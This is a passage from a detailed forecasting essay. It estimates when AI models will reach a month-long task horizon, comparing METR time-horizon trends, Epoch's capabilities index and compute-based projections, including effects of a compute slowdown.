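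It is also debatable whether the acceleration was a one-time jump, a lasting increase in the rate of progress, or both. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and no other change in the rate, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. When dprkay drew new trend lines without Anthropic's Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted quite well. The distinction matters for dating milestones. At 15 points a year, a jump of ten points brings every later milestone forward by eight months, while a lasting increase in the rate saves more time the further away the milestone is.

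### Dates from effective compute

The AI Futures Project estimates that GPT-5 is about four orders of magnitude above GPT-4 in effective compute. METR's January figures list 50% horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a difference of 5.9 doublings. That is about 1.5 doublings per order of magnitude, so the 5.75 doublings to the milestone would require about 3.9 more orders of magnitude. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so effective compute grew by about 1.7 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the milestone would arrive in September 2028, 28 months after May 2026.

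The estimate of four orders of magnitude does not affect this date. If the AI Futures Project had estimated two, each order would have been worth three doublings, the milestone would have been half as many orders away, and effective compute would have been growing half as fast, so the wait would still be 28 months. The forecast therefore just extends a time-horizon trend through two models, in which the horizon doubles every 4.9 months. Effective compute affects the forecast only when the forecaster has a reason to expect its growth to change.

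The cancellation fails if the two numbers come from different sources. A separate estimate has effective compute growing about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Dividing 3.9 orders by that rate gives 3.3 years, which moves the milestone to August 2029. The later date comes from combining inconsistent estimates, not from a forecast slowdown. The AI Futures figure implies growth of about 45-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the two sources imply different amounts of progress per order of magnitude. At 15-fold a year, the step between those models was only 2.8 orders, each worth 2.1 doublings. Using the 15-fold figure for both parts of the calculation gives September 2028 again.

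The table gives the dates from all three scales, starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026.

| Scale and assumption | Distance | Pace | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, trend since 2024 | 5.75 doublings | 89 days each | October 2027 |
| Time horizon, later estimates | 5.75 doublings | 4 months each | April 2028 |
| Time horizon, trend since 2023 | 5.75 doublings | 131 days each | May 2028 |
| Time horizon, trend since 2019 | 5.75 doublings | 196 days each | June 2029 |
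| ECI, 5 points a doubling | 29 points | 14 to 15 points a year | April to May 2028 |
| Effective compute, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 3.9 orders of magnitude | 1.7 orders a year | September 2028 |
| Effective compute, mixed sources | 3.9 orders of magnitude | 1.2 orders a year | August 2029 |

Without the mixed-source row, the index and compute dates are within five months of the four-month time-horizon date. Changing only the fitting window on the time-horizon scale moves the date four times as far.

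### Where METR's tasks run out

All these dates rely on METR's measurements, which become less precise as models improve. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's best estimate of the model's 50% horizon was 12 hours, but with so few failures to limit the estimate from above, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

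The 80% horizon is more reliable. Marcus objected to claims that Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph, because the suite still has plenty of room at 80% success even if it has little at 50%. He is right that a 3.1-hour horizon falls well within the range of METR's tasks, which is a good reason to date the 80% version of the milestone. The ceiling still affects it somewhat, because both horizons come from the same curve. Uncertainty about the longest tasks makes the curve's slope uncertain, which makes the 80% horizon uncertain too.

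The curve can be sensitive to regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values when data are thin. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. A penalty on the slope flattens the curve. For a model that passes around 70% of the tasks, a flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length and reaches 50% at a longer one, so the 80% horizon is too short and the 50% horizon too long. The uncorrected figures for Opus 4.6 fit that pattern. Its 80% horizon was about one hour, a fourteenth of its 50% horizon, when a quarter to a sixth is more usual.

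The correction has little effect on the dates. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks of progress at a doubling time of four months. METR published its estimate of an 89-day doubling time before the correction. Removing a third of a doubling from the roughly eight since the start of 2024 would lengthen the doubling time to about 93 days and move the October 2027 date by three weeks.

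Human completion times are another possible source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, because successful attempts alone underestimate the length of tasks that many people fail. If horizons double every four months, this brings the milestone forward by six to ten weeks. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between individual people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, moving the milestone by nearly five months.

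Doubling times changed much less, by under 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler identifies one bias that could change the slope but had no data to test it. If METR's stronger participants tended to do the harder tasks, their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are. METR would then have underestimated how fast horizons are growing.

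METR's November update addresses the ceiling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and it reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger models, but METR has to estimate how long people would take on them, so uncertainty about human times could matter more as the suite grows.

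### Whether each doubling is equally hard

Extending the time-horizon trend to 167 hours is safest if each doubling of task length makes tasks harder for AI by about the same amount. METR's curve builds in that assumption. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested it by reanalysing METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They started with a version of METR's equation in which all models share a slope:

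log-odds of success = a − β log2(t)

Here a is the model's ability, β is the shared slope and t is the human time for the task. The log-odds of success is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. Each doubling of t takes β off the log-odds, whether the doubling is from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this with

log-odds of success = a − β f(log2(t))

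where f can be any smooth curve that never falls. It converts human time into difficulty for an AI. A straight f would support METR's assumption.

In a fuller version of the model, each task has its own difficulty, scattered around the value f predicts, and related tasks can be harder or easier as a group. This version also accounts for the tendency of an AI model's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs would have had the same result on every attempt, but in METR's data 83% did. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks.

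The fitted curve was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so getting from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check that the flat stretch wasn't caused by overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian split the tasks by family into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both of their statistical models predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

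For today's leading models, the old and new methods nearly agree, so a forecaster can keep the 3.1-hour starting point. The recent trend also holds. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities, rescaled to METR's units, and the graph almost matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. METR's method may therefore have tracked general ability at software tasks more closely than it tracked the length of task a model can do. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth on METR's chart is exponential.

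The more serious difficulty is that the longest tasks in METR's data take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the nearly straight relation will continue beyond them. Of the 5.75 doublings to the milestone, the first 3.3 take the horizon from 3.1 to 30 hours, and the other 2.5 lie outside the data. At four months a doubling, those 2.5 take ten months. The milestone would move from April 2028 to November 2027 if each of them needed half as much extra ability as the earlier ones, and to February 2029 if each needed twice as much.

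A flat stretch would bring the date forward but make the milestone less impressive, because a model that could do 167-hour tasks would be only slightly more able than one that could do 30-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a graph of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons so that readers can spot such stretches. The graph can show a flat stretch at these lengths only after METR has tested models on tasks that long.

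### The kind of work the milestone covers

"A month-long task" also doesn't specify the kind of task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to verify. An AI can check such work immediately with automatic tests and keep trying until it succeeds. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at four months per doubling. Two forecasters who agree on the trend, the length and the reliability level could therefore give dates nearly a year and a half apart because one has in mind a well-tested program and the other ordinary software work.

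Naam compares METR's results with how AI performs inside AI companies and finds a gap in the other direction. In his analysis, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure above the one the company reported to adjust for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He calculates that index-based estimates are 33 and 41 times these task lengths, and adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Going from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings. Even at four months per doubling, counting from October 2026, OpenAI's figure would not reach 167 hours until November 2029.

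Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the company's code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio applied here, a 16-minute job at OpenAI might count as 80 minutes to nearly five hours on METR's scale, compared with the nine hours implied by the index. The unexplained factor would then be about two to seven instead of 33. Naam allows for up to a tenfold difference between the two ways of timing tasks and still considers the gap very large. The contractor comparison used too few problems to settle how much of the gap is real, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI's figure has grown slowly.

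Tasks that require judgement are even harder to place on the scale. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design evaluations that METR's researchers would find useful. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster can't start a trend from a task on which every attempt has failed, so if the milestone includes this kind of work, 3.1 hours is the wrong starting point, even if the estimated doubling time is accurate.

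## What models measured on two scales show about conversion

The April 2028 date from the index depends on a conversion rate of five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon. Researchers estimate such rates by plotting the scores of models measured on both scales, fitting a line, and taking its slope. When Epoch AI made its rough estimate of five points, the ECI did not include METR's results, so the calculation did not force the two scales to agree.

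The conversion rate calculated from GPT-4 and GPT-5 is rough. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists them at 125.8 and 150 points, and METR's January time horizons for them are 5.9 doublings apart, so the rate is about 4.1 points per doubling. But Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so the rate could be anywhere from 2.9 to 6 points per doubling. The low end would put the 167-hour milestone in July 2027, and the high end would put it in September 2028.

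Models also scatter around the average rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are less than a tenth of a point apart on the ECI, but METR puts their 50% horizons at 293 and 214 minutes. That difference is almost half a doubling, or nearly two months of progress at four months per doubling.

### Predicting horizons from an index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, using Epoch AI's method and extra results from internal benchmarks. It graphs the scores in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. For *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI read the scores off the graph and fitted a straight line relating them to the logarithm of METR's time horizon. For the 50% horizon, the line explained more than 99% of the variation. The fit for the 80% horizon was clear but looser.

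The line predicted that Mythos Preview would have a horizon of 40.3 hours at 50% reliability and 5.5 hours at 80%. METR measured at least 16 hours and about 3.1 hours, respectively. The consultant had warned that METR's tasks were too short to check the 50% prediction and had proposed the 80% horizon as the better test. The prediction for the 80% horizon was 77% too high, which is 0.8 of a doubling, or a little over three months if the horizon doubles every four months. A forecaster who started from 5.5 hours instead of 3.1 would date the 167-hour milestone to January 2028 instead of April 2028.

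The 50% prediction was probably also too high. A model's 50% horizon is usually four to six times its 80% horizon, which would put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 12 to 19 hours.

A miss of this size is possible even with an R² above 0.99, because R² compares the misses with the whole range of the data, and time horizons cover a very wide range. If the fitted models were spread evenly over seven doublings, an R² of 0.99 would still allow typical misses of about 0.2 doublings. R² also describes only the models used to fit the line, and Mythos Preview was stronger than any of them.

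Several things could explain the miss. METR tested an early version of the model, which may have been weaker than the one Anthropic scored. Mythos Preview may be better at the index's benchmarks than at METR's tasks. Or each further doubling may now take more index points, which would matter far more for distant milestones. One model isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The miss itself is also uncertain, since it shrinks to half a doubling with Naam's figure of four hours instead of 3.1.

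The ECI doesn't provide independent evidence about Mythos Preview either. Todd had contrasted a reading that put the model on the ECI trend with one from Anthropic's index that showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader pointed out that both used Anthropic's data, because Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to ECI points, and Todd agreed to clarify the passage. The conversion can also introduce error. In its first graph, Anthropic set the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 instead of the June release. Epoch AI puts the October release at 134.1, so anyone who read scores near that model as ordinary ECI points would have been off by about four points, almost the equivalent of a doubling.

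Such predictions can also change when the model has taken no new tests. In February 2026, before METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex, one forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI's data and refitted the index on ten benchmarks that were difficult or involved agents. The forecaster then regressed the logarithm of METR's horizon on the new index, using eight models from 2025 and giving the strongest up to twice the weight of the weakest. The predicted horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex was close to the 8.7 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers had guessed on average. The prediction for Opus 4.6 was far above their guess of 7.9 hours, largely because the model scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that had the highest difficulty rating of the ten benchmarks in the new index.

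Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did extremely well on ARC-AGI-2. The refitted index rated that benchmark as easier and the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as harder, and GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. The forecaster had guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6, distrusting the original estimate and suspecting that companies publish their best benchmark results. METR later estimated 12 hours, nearly half a doubling above that guess, though its interval was wide enough to include almost any of these predictions.

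### How much of the correlation is just time

Two quantities that both rise steadily over time will correlate closely whatever they measure, and the slope of the line between them will be the ratio of their growth rates. If the ECI rises 15 points a year while horizons double three times a year, a regression will give about five points per doubling, even if the index is useless for telling which of two models released in the same month has the longer horizon.

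Epoch AI similarly warns that the correlations it found between benchmarks depend heavily on which models people have tested. The median rank correlation was 0.73 for pairs of benchmarks overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. METR's measurements run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to models from the last year, and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a short enough period that benchmarks can rank them differently.

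If two scales correlate mostly because scores on both rise over time, the correlation is still useful for converting past trends from one scale to the other. But it is much weaker evidence that the relation between the scales would hold if one trend changed pace, which is when a forecaster most needs a conversion curve.

### How few models link compute to horizons

A more basic problem with linking compute to horizons is that very few models have public figures for both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled public records for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 43 had training-compute estimates and 26 had METR horizons, but only seven had both.

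All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Nearly all the closed systems had a horizon, but 19 of the 27 had no compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. Developers stopped disclosing compute at about the time their models became the ones forecasters most want to know about. A line fitted to the seven models with both measurements therefore describes an older and unusual group, and it can't separate the effect of compute from those of better algorithms, better data or different testing. Experiments within a single family of models can avoid some of these problems.

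Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record (73%) came from METR's current time-horizon programme. This concentration is less serious than it sounds, since measuring 26 systems at two reliability levels would produce all 52 results. But results based on the same tasks and curve-fitting can share the same errors, so these aren't 52 independent confirmations of a trend.

Costa's third finding concerns a change of test suite. Seven systems had horizons on both the original METR suite and Time Horizon 1.1. When he plotted the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old ones, the slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. On that estimate, a model one doubling ahead of another on the old suite is 1.2 doublings ahead on the new one. A four-month doubling time on the old suite would become 3.3 months on the new one, and a wait of 5.75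 doublings would fall from 23 months to 19 without any change in the AI systems. With a slope of 1.021, the bottom of the interval, the wait would fall by only two weeks.

Small changes in slope are nearly impossible to detect with only seven models. Costa calculates that a sample of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 1 only if the difference is about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. METR enlarged its suite again in November, so anyone converting horizons between the newest version and older ones will have the same difficulty unless METR reruns many old models.

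The choice of transformation can matter even more than the number of models. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 on a log-odds scale, 1.31 on raw percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. The new test therefore appears to shift every score by about the same amount on the log-odds scale, but to roughly double the differences between models on the logarithmic scale.

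The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa selected the systems partly for a compute analysis he had hoped to do, so 7 out of 62 is not an estimate for all AI models. His slope calculation also ignores the error in the old horizons. But compute figures for recent closed models are missing regardless of how he chose his sample, and their absence is the main obstacle to checking a compute forecast against measured horizons.

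### Compute, release dates and scores as predictors

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested how well several scales would have predicted later benchmark scores (*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, 2025). They divided 38 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks into four groups by release date, then fitted their equations to the earlier groups to predict the next group's scores.

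Pimpale and colleagues compared four predictors of a model's scores: training compute, release date, Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, and the first principal component of the benchmark scores. Chatbot Arena is a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The first principal component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It works much like a simple version of the ECI. When they predicted a benchmark, they left it out of the sum.

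The principal component had the smallest typical error, at 6.8 percentage points, followed by Elo at 8.0, compute at 10.2 and release date at 14.6. Measures of output therefore converted into other measures of output more accurately than inputs did. Release date came last because companies release strong and weak models in the same month.

But a forecaster doesn't know a future model's scores and has to start from a date or an amount of compute. Pimpale and colleagues therefore also tested forecasts that start from these inputs, for the best models at each point in time. Some forecasts predicted the benchmark score directly, while others predicted Elo or the principal component first and then converted it to a benchmark score.

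| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error starting from compute | Typical error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date was the worst predictor for models in general, but it gave the best forecasts for leading models when it was used to predict an intermediate score, which was then used to predict the final one. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that a leading model's release date reflects both growing compute and improving algorithms, while their compute figures cover only the first stage of training. This result supports forecasting from calendar trends over short periods. But there were few leading models to test on, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts of a milestone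 two years away.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores on real agent benchmarks by converting date to Elo and then Elo to score, because compute figures were no longer available for most leading models. For January 2026, they predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified with the best agent software and 54% with a simple agent. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was about six points above one of the best published scores of the time. At the pace of the forecast, which rises from 87% to 90% in about two months, it was roughly three months too early. They had worried instead that their forecasts would be too low, because their method did not account for models that use more computation while answering.

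The forecast of 90% around March 2026 had a different problem, because the equation assumed that a perfect model would score 100%. When OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026, it found that at least 59% of the 138 problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about one in six of the benchmark's total, so even a model that solved every problem correctly might not have scored 90%.

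For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 66% by January 2026 with the best agent software and 55% with the simple agent. For RE-Bench, they predicted a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts. They expected AI to reach 1 around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

The choice of agent software made almost as much difference as a change of scale would. With the simple agent, the forecast date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was January 2028, nearly two years later than with the best agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple agent and 62% with the best public one. A conversion curve fitted to one kind of agent may not work for another, even for the same model.

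### The speed-up of 2024

If the conversion curve between the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon is straight, growth on the two scales must speed up at the same moment and by the same factor. Epoch AI found that the ECI's growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, but that growth in METR's horizons sped up by only 40%, in October 2024. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the conversion rate changed. The ECI now rises 15 points a year while the time horizon doubles three times, so each doubling corresponds to five points. Before the speed-up, the rates were about 8 points and 2.1 doublings a year, or 3.7 points per doubling. If the number of points per doubling rose by the same proportion again, to 6.8, the date on the ECI would be eight or nine months later.

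But another estimate of the horizon's speed-up reverses the result. *METR Time Horizons*, which uses the ECI's similar speed-up as a sanity check, reports that horizon growth rose from threefold to tenfold a year. On those figures, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to 4.5 index points after the speed-up, slightly fewer than the 5 before it. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* also warns that its index estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. So the one large change of pace in the record doesn't settle whether the conversion rate is constant.

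Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more carefully. It fitted four measures of progress with eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, and compared how well each curve predicted results up to six months after the data used to fit it. For the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best curve was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In a later analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for other models.

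Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the analysis doesn't determine the new growth rate. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

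Lewis doubts that the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other here. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, he argues that both may have sped up because both began to use more reasoning-heavy tests just as reasoning models arrived. For the ECI, he points to many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks, so scores on them rise faster for the same gain in capability. When he removed the penalty that Epoch AI uses to keep slopes moderate, the ratio was about two. Epoch AI's equation allows for different slopes in principle, but Lewis worries that the new benchmarks also changed what the index measures, tilting it towards what the new models do best.

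In METR's suite, the change comes between two collections of tasks. The easiest quarter or so are single-step questions that take people seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks from HCAST. A long task is roughly a chain of single steps, so small gains in reliability compound. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row 35% of the time, and at 95% per step it completes them 60% of the time. Steady improvement would therefore look slow on the single-step questions and fast on HCAST. In METR's data, models' scores start to rise faster once they have completed about a quarter of the tasks.

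Lewis also thinks this explains the odd result that changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated 50% horizon by about 25%. Without those failures, the single slope that METR fits to all the tasks is steeper, and the curve drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. The evidence fits his account, but it also fits a real acceleration that coincided with benchmarks becoming steeper, which the index correctly allowed for. Older benchmarks could have shallow slopes simply because most of the tested models are recent and score near the maximum on them. WeirdML doesn't settle the question, because a straight line would be expected both if it is a benchmark with a shallow slope that escaped the distortion, as Lewis holds, and if it is a task that recent training neglected, as Epoch AI holds. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis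 supports Lewis's premise that tasks in METR's suite don't get harder at an even rate, but they found the irregular stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, not at the join between seconds and minutes.

The objection affects some dates more than others. A forecaster who extends the trend since 2024 is using results from after the tests changed, so the date stays the same if those tests remain in use. A forecast that progress will return to its earlier pace depends on the acceleration having been real, because otherwise there was no slower pace to return to. If the change in tests distorted both scales at the same time, it would have made them look more closely related than they are. A conversion between them could then fail when METR and the makers of benchmarks next change their tests in different ways.

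### Beyond the measured range

Such changes are certain to occur before the milestone. Different benchmarks determine the index value at different points on the scale. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which has competition problems. GPT-5 scores 91% on the competition problems and 27% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, which has research-level questions. The next 29 points on the ECI will depend on even harder benchmarks, and the corresponding METR horizons will depend on tasks that take people weeks. The data behind the past correlation between the two scales include neither those benchmarks nor those tasks.

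Every model so far could therefore lie close to a straight line, and the line could still bend soon afterwards. Todd notes that many people expect it to bend upwards, because the planning and error correction an AI needs for tasks lasting weeks should also be enough for tasks lasting months. A reader of his essay had come to doubt this. A junior developer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks is not necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a million-line project over several years. If AI is similar, later doublings could require new skills and take more index points each.

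The projected date of the milestone shifts by about two years depending on why the prediction for Mythos Preview missed. If the model was simply weak for its index value and later models return to the fitted line, the index needs to rise only about 25 more points, and the milestone arrives in January 2028. The other possibility is that the line has started to bend. The regression had put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon 1.7 doublings above that of Opus 4.6. If the real gain was 0.8 doublings smaller, as the 80% result suggests, each doubling took almost twice as many index points as before. If that continues and the index still rises 14.5 points a year, the milestone arrives in early 2030. The horizon of Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to rely much on the later date, but a correlation above 0.99 among the earlier models is compatible with both dates.

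## What compute growth explains: model families and slowdown projections

The dates so far mostly come from extending trends in calendar time, which assumes that the causes of progress will keep their recent pace. One of those causes, growth in training compute, is expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have increased the training compute of the largest models about fivefold a year, and continuing until 2030 would require roughly 3,000 times as much as today. Extending past trends doesn't account for the possibility that chips, electricity or money will run short before then.

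A calendar trend and a compute-based projection give the same date if compute keeps growing at its past rate, because converting past horizon growth into compute and back doesn't change the date. They give different dates only when the compute forecaster expects compute growth to change. The size of the gap then depends on how much of past progress came from compute, directly or indirectly.

### Horizons that grow in proportion to compute

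Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker work this out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their first equation is

Y = F(AC)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is the algorithmic multiplier, and F is some unknown function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is experimental compute, which developers use to test ideas. The exponent λ sets how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β sets how much harder each further improvement is to find.

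Let g stand for the growth rate of a quantity, and let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The first equation then gives

gY = γ(gC + gA)

Dividing the second equation by A shows that gA is proportional to E^λ/A^β. When experimental compute grows quickly, this ratio rises and algorithms improve faster, until A^β is growing as fast as E^λ. From then on, gA = (λ/β)gE. At today's growth rates, Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithms to get halfway to this balance within months. If training and experimental compute also keep a fixed proportion, both grow at the same rate as total research compute, gR, and

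gY = γ(1 + λ/β)gR

If γ, λ and β are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. That inference is less secure now that METR's estimates show that horizons have doubled much faster since 2024. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the speed-up requires either faster growth in compute or a change in γ, λ or β.

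The second equation has no term for researchers, so only experimental compute limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves AI without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. In an appendix, they add human researchers, using an estimate that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and a growth rate of 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding labour makes little difference because staff numbers grow slowly, but that might not hold if AI systems did the research.

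### The test on Llama and Qwen

Few models have both a public compute figure and a METR horizon, so Whitfill and colleagues used families of open models, whose developers train several sizes by nearly the same method. A is fixed within a family, so the theory predicts that the logarithm of the horizon is linear in the logarithm of compute, with the same slope γ in every family.

They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Most of the horizons are estimates converted from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A fit to all 30 data points, with one shared slope and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, gave an R² of 0.906.

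The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error, using a published formula for the best balance of model size and data. This raised the R² to 0.949.

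The slope was about 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, or about 1.5 doublings. The AI Futures Project's estimate for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also works out to 1.5 doublings per order of magnitude. This agreement is encouraging because the two figures come from different models and methods.

Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive, since it covers only two model families and some of the flattening remains. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it shows how compute converts into horizons but not whether better algorithms depend on experimental compute. That half of the theory matters just as much in a slowdown.

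Letting γ fall as compute grows improved the fit to 0.972 and increased the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

### How late a slowdown makes the milestone

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that growth after 2030 would match that of 2029–2030. In this forecast, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly.

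The slowdown moves a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and delays the same horizon at 80% reliability by seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress needed falls in the slow period. The 80% milestone is two to two and a half doublings beyond the 50% one. Those doublings would take about a year and a half on the simple trend, and the slowdown adds three years, the difference between the two delays. Each doubling in the slow period therefore takes roughly two years instead of seven months.

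The forecast is sensitive to the spending plan. In OpenAI's data, compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so doubling research compute corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. If OpenAI had twice the planned compute throughout, a milestone in the slow period would arrive about two years earlier. Whitfill and colleagues provide a web tool where users can enter a different spending path.

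Time horizons have since grown faster than the baseline, which doubles every seven months. At that rate, GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 would have grown to 8.7 hours by May 2026, when METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos Preview is Anthropic's model and the spending path is OpenAI's. The faster growth still matters for the forecast, because a slowdown in 2028 can delay only the milestones that AI has not reached by then.

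As before, the table starts from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. It assumes that compute growth changes in January 2028 and that horizon growth changes in proportion. A fall to 30% roughly matches the slowdown that OpenAI's projection implies.

| Doubling time before 2028 | Compute growth unchanged | Compute growth halves | Compute growth falls to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | October 2027 | October 2027 | October 2027 |
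| 4 months | April 2028 | July 2028 | November 2028 |
| 196 days | June 2029 | November 2030 | September 2032 |

The larger slowdown delays the milestone by more than three years on the slowest trend, but by only seven months if horizons double every four months until 2028. The seven-year delay therefore depends as much on the slow trend that Whitfill and colleagues started from as on OpenAI's spending plan. An earlier slowdown would cause a longer delay on every trend.

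### Why effective compute is not an independent scale

Developers can count the operations in a training run, but the multiplier A depends on how researchers measure capability. A training method that improves performance on coding but not on images will raise A if the researcher uses METR's tasks, but will hardly raise it if the researcher uses a benchmark of photographs.

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by the time horizon itself. They rearrange their equation for horizon growth to get

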